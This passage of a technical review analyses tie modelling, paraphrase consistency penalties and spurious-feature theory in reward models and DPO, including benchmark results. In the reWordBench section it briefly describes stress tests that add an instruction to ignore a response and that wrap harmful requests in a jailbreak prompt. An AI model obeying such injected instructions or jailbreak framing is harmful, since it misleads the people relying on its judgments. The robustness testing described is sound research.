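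In DPO, the effect of θ depends on β, because the implicit reward is β times a log-ratio of probabilities. With θ = 3 and β = 1, the policy has to triple the odds of the winner against the loser, relative to the original model, before the predicted chance of a win reaches one half. With β = 0.1, it has to multiply those odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

### What ignoring ties does to the scores

Most preference datasets force annotators to choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what this does to a Bradley–Terry reward model if people really follow the Rao–Kupper model and pick at random when they see a tie. The first response then wins with its Rao–Kupper win probability plus half of the tie probability. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry model fits that frequency with a score difference of

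Δ̂ = Δ + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−Δ)) ]

where Δ is the true difference. The logarithm always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the estimated gap is too small. The error can't exceed log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.51 for θ = 3 and 0.96 for θ = 5. At θ = 3, a true difference of 2 shrinks to 1.61.

A random choice has the same average effect as a soft label of 1/2, so the formula also shows how much balanced labels shrink real gaps when annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model.

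The size of the distortion depends heavily on the assumed model of ties, and so does the case against discarding them. For a true difference of 2, a Bradley–Terry model would arrive at these estimates:

| How people actually judge | Ties discarded | Ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| Davidson, ν = 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

If Davidson's model is right, discarding ties wastes data but doesn't bias the scores, because Luce's axiom keeps the odds of winning among the remaining comparisons at exp(Δ), where Δ is the score difference. Splitting ties evenly between the two responses halves that difference. If the Rao–Kupper model is right, discarding ties exaggerates the difference.

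None of these errors reverses the order of a single pair, so it isn't obvious that they harm a policy. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, and in reinforcement learning, halving every score difference has the same effect as doubling β. The Rao–Kupper distortion is less simple because it shrinks some gaps proportionally more than others. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 2 and 4, with θ = 3. The formula gives estimated gaps of 1.61 between neighbors and 3.51 between the outer two, but twice 1.61 is only 3.23. No single set of scores satisfies all three, so the formula is exact only when a prompt has two responses. With more, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are a compromise among the gaps.

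### Experiments with the Rao–Kupper loss

Liu, Ge and Zhu trained separate reward models in only one experiment. They defined a random true reward for short sequences of numbers, drew labels from the Rao–Kupper model, and trained the same neural network with each loss. For the Bradley–Terry network, they gave each tie a random winner. The Bradley–Terry network's average error in the score difference was larger than the Rao–Kupper network's by 0.021 at θ = 2, 0.024 at θ = 5 and 0.035 at θ = 10. The direction agrees with the theory, which was almost certain because the Rao–Kupper model generated the labels. The advantage is also tiny compared with the theoretical limit, which is 1.6 at θ = 10.

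They then proposed a correction for existing datasets without ties. At each training step, it finds the true difference that would have produced the model's current difference, and subtracts the bias before computing the Bradley–Terry loss. As they describe it, the correction seems to have the wrong sign. In the example with a true difference of 2, the better response wins 83% of the forced choices, so training stops when the corrected difference reaches 1.61. The reward model's own difference is then 1.28, which is further from 2 than the 1.61 it would have learned without the correction. Adding the bias instead of subtracting it would recover the true value.

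DPO with the correction nevertheless did better than ordinary DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of over 160,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. With Pythia-160M, a very small language model, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at θ = 5. With the larger Pythia-2.8B, the corrected policy's answers won 55.8% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO's with Llama 3 70B as the judge, and 53.7% with Qwen2 72B. Either the code differs from the description or the gain has another cause. A baseline of 53.3% is barely better than guessing, so almost any change to the loss might have helped.

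In their last experiment, Liu, Ge and Zhu used actual tie labels, which came from the same two large language models rather than from people. The models read the pairs in HH-RLHF and answered yes or no to whether the two responses were equally good. Llama found 847 ties (about 0.5% of the dataset) and Qwen found 3,553 (about 2%). Liu, Ge and Zhu kept θ at 5 because it had given the best accuracy in the earlier test. That value predicts a tie two thirds of the time for equal responses and about a fifth of the time at a difference of 3, which plainly doesn't match how often these models declared ties.

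The full dataset had too few ties for them to have much influence, so they built smaller training sets with a higher share of ties. They trained Pythia-2.8B on each set with the Rao–Kupper loss and with ordinary DPO. The Rao–Kupper policy's win rate rose with the share of ties. With Llama as the labeler and Qwen as the judge, it stayed above 50% once ties made up more than a fifth of the data. The results were somewhat weaker with the roles reversed, perhaps because Qwen labeled too many pairs as ties.

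The win rate was well above 50% when the training set consisted entirely of ties, but this is weak evidence that the model learned from them. DPO starts with the policy equal to the original model, so every implicit reward difference is zero. The tie loss has zero slope there, so training on ties alone should leave the policy unchanged. Ordinary DPO learns from a nearly arbitrary winner in each pair. The most likely explanation is that an untrained model beat one that bad labels had damaged. Handling ties properly was useful because it avoided some harm, but that is a weaker finding than an improvement from the ties themselves.

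### Both models in direct preference optimization

Chen and colleagues put both models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarization. They used the settings from the worked example, θ = 3 and ν = 2, without tuning them. (Their formula has 2ν in place of ν, so they report ν = 1.) They created synthetic ties by sampling eight responses to each prompt and, according to their slides, treating those with the closest scores as tied. The translation scores came from BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. The summary scores came from the implicit reward of an earlier DPO model.

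Their main finding was that adding ties reduced the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, the model that training starts from, even with ordinary DPO. In theory, this is because an ideal DPO policy's odds between two responses equal the reference model's odds multiplied by a power of the annotators' win-to-loss odds. For a tie, the annotators' odds are 1, so the policy should keep the reference model's odds for that pair.

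This also means that a tie in DPO doesn't make two responses equally likely. If the reference model writes a padded answer ten times as often as a concise one, a policy that fits the tie perfectly will do the same. The tie prevents training from increasing this preference for padding, but it can't remove it.

The table gives the best result for each method over a range of β, with the KL divergence in parentheses. COMET is another automatic translation metric, and PairRM is a separately trained model that compares the summaries with 256 human-written ones.

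| Training | Chinese–English, BLEURT | French–English, COMET | Summaries, PairRM win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, strict pairs only | 67.1 (29) | 86.5 (11) | 71.5% (57) |
| DPO, strict pairs and ties | 66.6 (18) | 86.5 (9) | 69.5% (71) |
| Rao–Kupper, strict pairs and ties | 67.1 (12) | 86.1 (16) | 68.0% (12) |
| Davidson, strict pairs and ties | 67.1 (13) | 86.3 (10) | 71.5% (54) |

The Chinese–English results are the clearest support for the two tie models. Both matched DPO's best score with less than half the divergence, and DPO given the same ties scored slightly lower. The column and this comparison exclude one DPO run that reached 67.7 by writing translations three times as long as the references.

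The French–English results don't fit the pattern. Ordinary DPO scored as well on COMET with ties as without them, at a lower divergence, and both tie models scored slightly worse. The Rao–Kupper policies also tended to write too much. At β = 1, their translations were 50% longer than the references, and their BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference wording, was 26, against 39 for DPO on strict pairs. Their BLEURT scores were nearly the same, at 76.3 and 76.5. The training pairs were also selected using BLEURT, so a policy could learn to make errors that BLEURT doesn't penalize.

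For summaries, the tie models' advantage appears only when the policy stays fairly close to the reference. At a divergence of about 10, Davidson's model won 67.2% of comparisons and DPO on strict pairs won 63.7%. With 256 summaries, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, and every run used the same random seed. The tie models did better at several values of β, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the difference is not firmly established.

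The version published at NeurIPS 2025 adds tasks with other kinds of ties. In ALMA-R-Preference, another Chinese–English dataset, Chen and colleagues treated translations as tied when different metrics ranked them in different orders, and the tie models improved on DPO by every metric. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they treated two random solutions as tied whenever all eight samples were correct. Starting from a model that solved 70.9% of the problems, the tie models again outperformed DPO. They attribute this to better preservation of already correct answers, which fits the theory well, since training on a tie between two correct solutions teaches the policy to leave both alone. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, added a tie model of the Rao–Kupper form to DPO and also reported better preference modeling than with ordinary DPO, using Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B.

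For reward modeling, the most relevant numbers are the implicit score differences on new pairs. Chen and colleagues measured them on 3,980 strict pairs and 3,980 ties from another Chinese–English test set. These are the results at β = 0.1:

| Training | Average difference on strict pairs | Standard deviation on ties |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, strict pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO, strict pairs and ties | 2.4 | 4.8 |
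| Rao–Kupper, strict pairs and ties | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, strict pairs and ties | 4.6 | 2.0 |

After ordinary DPO, the arbitrary differences between equal translations were larger than the typical difference between a better and a worse one. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO shrank both but didn't improve their ratio. With either tie model, the average difference on strict pairs was more than twice the spread on ties. The models also became better at telling ties from strict pairs. When the Rao–Kupper probabilities were used to classify the held-out pairs, the model trained with DPO on strict pairs was right 60% of the time and recognized 33% of the ties. Rao–Kupper training raised those figures to 73% and 72%, but lowered the share of strict pairs recognized from 87% to 75%.

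None of these experiments includes a comparison with balanced labels. Ordinary DPO needed a winner for each tie, and Chen and colleagues tested how much that choice mattered for summaries by reversing every winner. The win rate was 58.6% before and 60.9% after, while the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models reached 68.0% and 68.8% with the same β. The direction of the labels therefore hardly mattered, but forcing each tied pair to have a winner may have. A soft label of 1/2 would remove the forced winner without changing the loss on strict pairs. Without that comparison, the gains could come from the tie models' extra outcome, their margin on strict pairs, or no longer training on a false preference.

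## Penalties on the score difference between a response and its paraphrase

Balanced labels and tie models both treat equality as a possible result of a comparison. A consistency penalty needs no comparison, because it acts on the scores themselves. The developer takes a response y to a prompt x, has a language model write a paraphrase ỹ, and adds this term to the training loss:

λ (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

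Here r(x, y) is the score of y and λ is again the constraint weight, so the term equals λΔ². A language model can paraphrase any response, so the developer doesn't need annotators to find ties. The main loss can be the Bradley–Terry loss or another loss, such as regression on numerical ratings. As with balanced labels, the reward model has to learn how to order responses from the main loss.

### Squared, absolute and zero-margin penalties

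Squaring the difference is the most common choice, but there are others:

- Squared: λΔ²
- Absolute: λ|Δ|
- Zero-margin: λ max(0, |Δ| − ε)

The zero-margin penalty applies only when the gap exceeds a tolerance ε. The table gives the slope of each penalty for λ = 1 and ε = 0.5. The slope is how strongly the penalty pulls the two scores together. The last column repeats the balanced-label loss for comparison.

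| Δ | Squared | Absolute | Zero-margin | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |

The squared penalty's gradient is 40 times as large at a gap of 4 as at a gap of 0.1. That is useful if the largest gaps are the model's worst mistakes, but a large gap can also come from a bad paraphrase. If the rewrite of the painkiller answer left out the daily maximum, the reward model should score it much lower, but the squared penalty would push the two scores together more strongly than any other pair in the batch. The absolute penalty's gradient is the same size at every gap, so one faulty paraphrase does limited damage.

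The penalties also leave different score gaps. Suppose the rest of the training loss falls at a constant rate of 0.2 as the score of the longer paraphrase rises relative to the shorter one's. The squared penalty lets the gap grow to 0.1, where its slope reaches 0.2. The absolute penalty keeps the gap at zero because its slope of 1 is larger than 0.2. If the rate were 1.5, the gap would keep growing under the absolute penalty but stop at 0.75 under the squared penalty.

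With the zero-margin penalty, a pull of 0.2 widens the score gap to the full tolerance of 0.5. In a Bradley–Terry model, that gap gives the higher-scoring response a 62% chance of being preferred. A tolerance suits paraphrases that may be slightly worse than the original, since the model can still score the clearer wording slightly higher. But differences inside the tolerance can still decide which of several equally good samples best-of-n selects.

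Balanced labels behave like a squared penalty with λ = 1/8 when the gap is small and like an absolute penalty with λ = 1/2 when it is large.

### Origins in classifiers

Researchers first used consistency training in image classifiers. Techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, can make the network's prediction for the same image vary from pass to pass. *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen, 2016) added a loss that penalizes the difference between these predictions. The loss requires no label, so it also allows training on unlabeled images. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives the usual form, a weighted squared error between two predictions, and traces the idea to earlier work on "pseudo-ensembles".

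In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) applied the penalty to logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. They paired each image with an adversarial copy, which has small changes chosen to fool the network. They used a squared penalty and suggested two alternatives, the absolute penalty and the Huber loss, which is squared for small gaps and linear for large ones. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried rose from 3.9% to 27.9%.

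In one of their control experiments, Kannan and colleagues paired the logits of two random images, usually of different things. This also made networks much more robust on two smaller datasets, which complicates the explanation. They suspected that the penalty was just making all the logits smaller, and on one of the datasets, penalizing the size of the logits directly worked even better. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) examines this effect by factoring a common scale γ out of the logits. The squared pairing term then contains γ², so a network can reduce it by shrinking every logit.

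Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) later found in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that random pairing and the direct size penalty made adversarial images harder to find without making models truly robust to them. Pairing an image with its own adversarial copy may have helped, but by much less than the original paper reported.

The same problem can arise in a Bradley–Terry reward model. Suppose the two responses in a strict pair score 4 points apart, and a response and its paraphrase score 1 point apart. Halving every score raises the strict loss by only 0.11, while the squared penalty with λ = 1 falls by 0.75. The ranking of responses does not change, and the paraphrase gap is still a quarter of the strict gap. A smaller average gap between paraphrases is therefore weak evidence of progress unless the developer also compares it with the gap on strict pairs.

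Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) applied logit pairing to text in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. Their baseline classifier rated "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2% likely, a gap of 7.8 between the logits. They defined a fair classifier as one whose predictions for such pairs differ by at most ε, the same tolerance as in the zero-margin penalty, but they trained with the absolute penalty. They warned that some substitutions should change the prediction, since "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not. In one variant, they therefore applied the penalty only to comments that human raters had labeled non-toxic, where such cases are less likely.

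### How reward models fail on reWordBench

Wu and colleagues conducted the main study of this kind of penalty for reward models. Their benchmark, reWordBench, applies 28 transformations to RewardBench, an established set of strict pairs. They first used it to measure how often reward models still rank the better response first.

Nine of the transformations follow fixed templates, for example by adding a random web address or a string of "and true is true". Ten imitate noise that might appear in a deployed model's input, including paraphrases, typing errors and speech-recognition mistakes. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety. For example, one swaps the answer formats in RewardBench's mathematics set, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under an "# Answer" heading.

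Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models. These are some of the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which scores each response separately, and for Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, which reads both responses and names the better one:

| Transformation | 8B reward model, accuracy before and after | 70B critic, accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one random word | 91% → 89% | 92% → 90% |
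| Put the better response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 95% → 81% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both responses | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Swap the answer formats in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| Replace letters with identical-looking characters | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Add "# bad" to each line of the correct code and "# good" to the wrong code | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
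| Append the wrong code after the correct code, where it never runs, and vice versa | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

Several of these models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Larger models weren't reliably more robust. One 70B model fell from 91% to 8% when a jailbreak prompt surrounded the harmful request, while the 8B model in the table lost one point. The best of the seven models that score responses separately also lost its lead on 18 of the 28 transformations.

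Some drops don't reveal a spurious preference. Two transformations encode the prompt with a letter-shifting cipher, so a model that can't decode it has to judge the responses without knowing the question. In one of them, the explanation in the prompt gives the shift as 13 letters when it is actually 2. The code comments are also deliberately hostile, and few policies would write them unless training rewarded doing so. Drops on paraphrases and swapped answer formats are better evidence of a spurious preference, because ordinary outputs vary in these ways.

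### Agreement or accuracy

To train a more consistent model, Wu and colleagues started from a Llama 3 model that already followed instructions. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which each response has five numerical ratings, and trained by regression. In simplified form, with one target rating s per response, their loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + λ (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

with λ = 10. The second term is the consistency penalty. Llama-3-70B-instruct wrote one paraphrase of each response, with instructions to keep the style and the exact meaning. Paraphrasing prompts as well had worked less well in early trials.

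They compared this with data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another training example with the same target:

(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)²

Both losses are lowest when both scores equal s, so a model that could fit every rating perfectly would end up in the same place either way. The difference lies in the errors that each loss tolerates. Suppose the target is 3:

| Score of the original | Score of the paraphrase | Augmentation loss | Loss with the penalty, λ = 10 |
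|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Augmentation gives the last row a lower loss than the middle one because one of its scores is correct instead of none. The penalty reverses that order because it depends only on the difference between the scores, not on whether they are correct. In the last row, it pulls the correct score of 3 down as strongly as it pulls the 2 up, and only the regression term brings both back towards 3.

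Augmentation also penalizes differences between the two scores. Its loss equals 2m² + Δ²/2, where m is the average error of the two scores and Δ is the difference between them, so it includes a squared consistency penalty with a weight of ½. The explicit penalty has twenty times that weight, so the experiment compares a weak consistency penalty with a strong one as much as it compares two different methods.

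Kannan and colleagues added logit pairing to ordinary adversarial training for a similar reason. A shared label gives the network no signal that an image and its adversarial copy are more closely related than any two images of the same class. Similarly, a shared rating of 3 doesn't distinguish a response and its paraphrase from two unrelated responses. Garg and colleagues tried both augmentation and logit pairing on toxic comments. They report that logit pairing addressed the unfair differences, but they don't list augmentation among the methods that did.

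### What the penalty gained and cost

The table shows ranking accuracy on RewardBench's four categories, first on the unaltered pairs and then averaged over the transformations.

| Category | Training | Unaltered | Transformed | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| | Augmentation | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| | Penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
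| | Augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| | Penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| | Augmentation | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
| | Penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| | Augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| | Penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

The penalized model has the smallest drop in accuracy from unaltered to transformed pairs in every category, and on Chat and Chat Hard its drop is about half that of the standard model. But a drop can also shrink because accuracy on the unaltered pairs is lower. On Chat Hard, lower accuracy on unaltered pairs accounts for 4.2 points of the reduction, and higher accuracy on transformed pairs accounts for 3.6. On Safety, the whole reduction comes from lower accuracy on unaltered pairs, and the penalized model is also less accurate than the standard one on transformed pairs,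 at 73.1% against 75.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model does worse on Safety because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety data. But HelpSteer2 has no explicit code or arithmetic data either, and accuracy on transformed pairs still rose on Reasoning.

Augmentation alone lowered accuracy on unaltered Safety examples by 4.8 points, out of a total drop of 5.7, so part of the problem may be the paraphrases themselves rather than the strength of the constraint.

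Wu and colleagues regard transformed accuracy as the better guide to quality, since a reward model may have overfitted to the style of RewardBench. This is reasonable for the swapped answer formats but less convincing for an average that also includes ciphers and scrambled letters. Best-of-n candidates are fluent answers from a single policy and look more like the unaltered pairs, on which the penalized model lost between 1.7 and 5.7 points. Even so, the penalized model selected better responses than the standard one in Wu and colleagues' own tests.

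The most surprising result is that, on Chat Hard, the penalty helped more with transformations the model had never trained on than with paraphrases, which it had. The average drop on transformations other than paraphrasing fell from 17.1 points to 8.9, while the drop on paraphrases hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. On Safety, paraphrasing caused a smaller drop with augmentation (2.4 points) than with the penalty (3.9). One possible reason is that the benchmark also paraphrases the prompt, while the training paraphrased only responses. Another is that the penalty makes the scores of a response and its paraphrase similar but does not depend on which of two different responses scores higher.

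Shrinking all the scores can't explain these gains, because ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. But the penalty might still have helped as a general regularizer. Applying the same penalty to random pairs of responses instead of paraphrases would test this, as Kannan and colleagues did with images.

Wu and colleagues also varied λ and measured the drop on one transformation, which puts the better response before the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. The drop shrank as λ increased, which is further evidence that the effect extends beyond paraphrases. But the size of the drop isn't enough to choose the best λ, since a very large λ could reduce the drop by making the model worse on the unaltered pairs.

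Other researchers can't repeat the test exactly because the original reWordBench data aren't public. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark from the paper's instructions to evaluate Crome, so their results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

### Consistency penalties in Bradley–Terry and other reward models

The λ = 10 model learned from ratings, which fix the scale of its scores. Most reward models learn from strict pairs instead, and the penalty has been tested less in that setting.

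Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, used a squared penalty almost by accident. They wanted to compare their own method with RRM, the earlier method that creates ties from responses to unrelated prompts. RRM used a pairwise preference model, and Lu and colleagues considered ties undefined in a Bradley–Terry model, so they penalized the squared score difference on each tie. (A target of 1/2 would also have worked.) These are the results on RewardBench for two sizes of Gemma 2:

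| Model | Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Bradley–Terry | 97.8% | 54.8% | 83.2% | 66.2% |
| 2B | RRM with squared penalty | 96.4% | 57.2% | 68.9% | 79.5% |
| 9B | Bradley–Terry | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% |
| 9B | RRM with squared penalty | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% |

Reasoning improved a great deal and Safety fell sharply. RRM also adds new strict pairs, so the penalty may not have caused either change. The ties themselves could explain some of the drop in Safety. A refusal written for one harmful request is often a good answer to another, so it is not equal in quality to a random off-topic response.

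Two other methods apply consistency within a single response. A reward model normally produces its score at the last word, and its outputs at earlier words mean little. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) adds a squared penalty on the difference between each intermediate score and the final one, which trains the intermediate scores to predict the final score. The method holds the final score fixed in this term to keep the penalty from pulling a good final score towards a poor intermediate one. A developer could do the same with paraphrases by holding the original response's score fixed and training only the paraphrase's score to match it. The penalty would then not directly pull the original's score towards that of a bad paraphrase, but training one score would still affect the other because both come from the same network.

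*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) links the scores of neighboring points in a response, most strongly where the next word was easy to predict. It rejects a plain penalty on the difference between these scores because they are arbitrary at the start of training, so making them agree achieves little. The same objection applies to paraphrases early in training, so a developer could raise λ gradually as the scores become meaningful.

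When a text has several paraphrases, the natural extension is to penalize the variance of their scores. The variance equals half the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from the set, so the penalty treats all versions equally rather than comparing each one to an original. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, used this penalty for a model that watches a robot and rates its progress on a task from 1 to 5. They paraphrased the instruction, for example "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl", and kept the robot's behavior the same. Three language models checked each paraphrase, and the researchers discarded it if any of the models found a change in meaning.

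They measured how often the same recording received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a successful one (4 or 5) when the instruction was worded differently. With the most heavily rewritten instructions, this happened for 20.0% of recordings with Qwen3-VL-4B and 5.7% after training with the variance penalty. The average rating error also fell from 1.02 to 0.37. However, the higher figures appear to come from the model before any reward training, so ordinary training on progress ratings may have produced much of the gain. RoboReward-4B, an existing reward model of the same size, is a better baseline. It gave contradictory scores for 8.6% of recordings and had an average error of 0.46.

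Their other results show that agreement between a model's ratings doesn't guarantee accuracy. With lightly reworded instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on only 5.1% of recordings, compared with 27.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, but Gemini's ratings were more accurate, with an average error of 0.68 against Claude's 1.0.

### Using rewrites to weight strict pairs

Rewrites can also be used to find strict pairs that train the model to have a spurious preference. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the winning response of each strict pair with simple rules that change formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases. During training, it measures how much the winner's lead over the loser changes when the rewrite replaces the winner, and it gives less weight to pairs whose lead depends on the formatting.

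Suppose the winner scores 3.0, the loser 2.4 and the rewritten winner 2.2. The lead changes from 0.6 to −0.2, a shift of 0.8, and the preference flips. The loser's score cancels out of the shift, which is just |r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ)|, the quantity in the absolute consistency penalty. DynaCF computes a sensitivity s by averaging this shift over the rewrites and adding an extra amount for flips. The weight of the pair in the Bradley–Terry loss is then

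w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Without the extra amount for the flip, the example pair would have a weight of 0.2. A pair whose winner has no valid rewrite keeps its full weight of 1.

DynaCF uses rewrites more gently than a penalty does, because it never forces two scores together. If a rewrite accidentally removes something valuable, the model only learns less from that pair. However, DynaCF can't teach the model that two responses are equal. It also has to hold the pair weights fixed when computing the gradient. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by becoming more sensitive to formatting, which would reduce the weights on difficult pairs.

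Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of two sizes on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and tested the models on three benchmarks. One of these, RM-Bench, varies the style of correct and incorrect responses. In its Hard part, the incorrect response has the more impressive style.

| Model | Training | RM-Bench, Easy | RM-Bench, Hard | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
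| Qwen3-4B | Bradley–Terry | 91.3% | 41.3% | 83.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Bradley–Terry | 90.3% | 49.8% | 86.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 87.5% | 68.0% |

Unlike the λ = 10 penalty, DynaCF didn't lower the overall score on unaltered benchmarks. The gains on the Hard part were large, but the smaller model only rose from below chance to chance, and the larger model improved very little on RewardBench 2.

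When Liu, Miao and colleagues trained a 4B model, the weights improved on ordinary training only if they were updated throughout. Ordinary training gave an overall RM-Bench score of 69.0%, and updating the weights throughout training raised it to 73.1%. Computing the weights only once gave 66.4% if done before training and 67.7% if done after a short warm-up. An untrained reward model's sensitivity to formatting is mostly noise, so weights computed early discard good pairs at random.

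The improvement may have causes other than spurious features. Under the published formula, a flip occurs whenever the rewrite scores below the loser, even if the original winner did too. DynaCF therefore also gives less weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Some of those pairs are mislabeled, and giving them less weight could help regardless of formatting. Testing DynaCF with only the score shift, without the flips, would separate the two effects.

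### Penalizing the features directly

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduces PRISM, which measures possible spurious features of each response instead of using rewrites. Simple rules compute the response's length and the variety of its vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates other features, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10. PRISM changes the Bradley–Terry loss to require a slightly larger lead for the preferred response when the two responses in a strict pair have similar spurious features, and to penalize the squared correlation between the scores and each feature across a batch.

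The extra lead is at most 0.1, which changes the slope of the strict loss at Δ = 0 only from −0.50 to −0.52, so the correlation penalty probably accounts for most of PRISM's effect. On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's scores correlated strongly with length. PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 84.7% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same collection of data. On the Hard part of RM-Bench, PRISM scored 46.9%, while one of the other models compared scored 53.0%.

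Removing the correlation between scores and a feature such as length is a different goal from giving paraphrases equal scores. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so an accurate reward model should give longer answers somewhat higher scores on average. A correlation penalty discourages this, while a paraphrase penalty compares two versions with the same content and still allows a higher score when a longer answer contains more useful information. It also matters which features the correlation penalty covers. Ye and colleagues include helpfulness among the attributes that GPT-4o rates, and a reward model whose scores did not correlate with helpfulness would be of little use.

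## Why tie pairs weaken reliance on spurious features

PRISM's correlation penalty covers only the features that a developer has named and measured. Tie pairs can make a reward model less sensitive to a spurious feature that nobody has identified, as long as some of the tied responses differ in it. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya et al., ICML 2026) presents a theory of this effect. Its method, tie training, adds ties with balanced labels to the strict pairs.

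### How strict pairs put weight on a spurious feature

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights. With accuracy as the one quality feature and length as the one spurious feature, the score difference on a strict pair is

Δ = w_q × (winner's accuracy − loser's accuracy) + w_s × (winner's length − loser's length)

An ideal reward model has w_s = 0.

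The theory also assumes that score differences (Δ) stay small. The Bradley–Terry loss is then close to the parabola log 2 − Δ/2 + Δ²/8, which is lowest at Δ = 2. Training therefore resembles a least-squares fit that aims to score the preferred response 2 points higher in every pair, whether it is slightly better or far better. A feature gets some weight if it makes the score differences more even across pairs.

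Setting the average slope to zero for each weight gives two equations:

M_qq w_q + M_qs w_s = 2m_q / β

M_qs w_q + M_ss w_s = 2m_s / β

Here m_q and m_s are the winners' average leads in accuracy and length. M_qq and M_ss are the second moments, or average squared differences, in accuracy and length. The cross moment M_qs is the average product of the two differences, and it is positive if the more accurate response tends to be longer. β is DPO's multiplier and equals 1 for an ordinary reward model.

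Take β = 1, second moments of 1, a cross moment of 0.5, and average leads of 0.2 in accuracy and 0.15 in length. The equations become w_q + 0.5w_s = 0.4 and 0.5w_q + w_s = 0.3. Their solution is w_q = 0.333 and w_s = 0.133, so length gets a positive weight although it has no bearing on quality. Changing the lead in length and the cross moment shows where this weight comes from:

| Winners' average lead in length | Cross moment | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
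|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.533 | −0.267 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |

In the first row, length and accuracy are unrelated, but winners are longer on average. Moya and colleagues call this mean spurious bias. It affects w_s from the first update, because the slope for w_s is −βm_s/2 at Δ = 0.

In the second row, winners are not longer than losers on average, but length still correlates with accuracy. Moya and colleagues call the result correlation leakage. The weight on length is negative here because winners that are far more accurate also tend to be longer. Penalizing length reduces their large score margins and allows a higher weight on accuracy, which helps with the other pairs. In the third row, both effects are present and partly offset each other.

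The two effects cancel completely in the last row, where winners are longer by exactly the amount that their accuracy predicts (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10). In the main theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning nonzero except in exact coincidences like this one. But one such exception is the textbook case, in which annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and respond to quality alone. The effects then cancel, and ordinary training on unlimited data gives length no weight. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the companion post, therefore goes too far in concluding that these methods make models put weight on every feature that correlates with true value.

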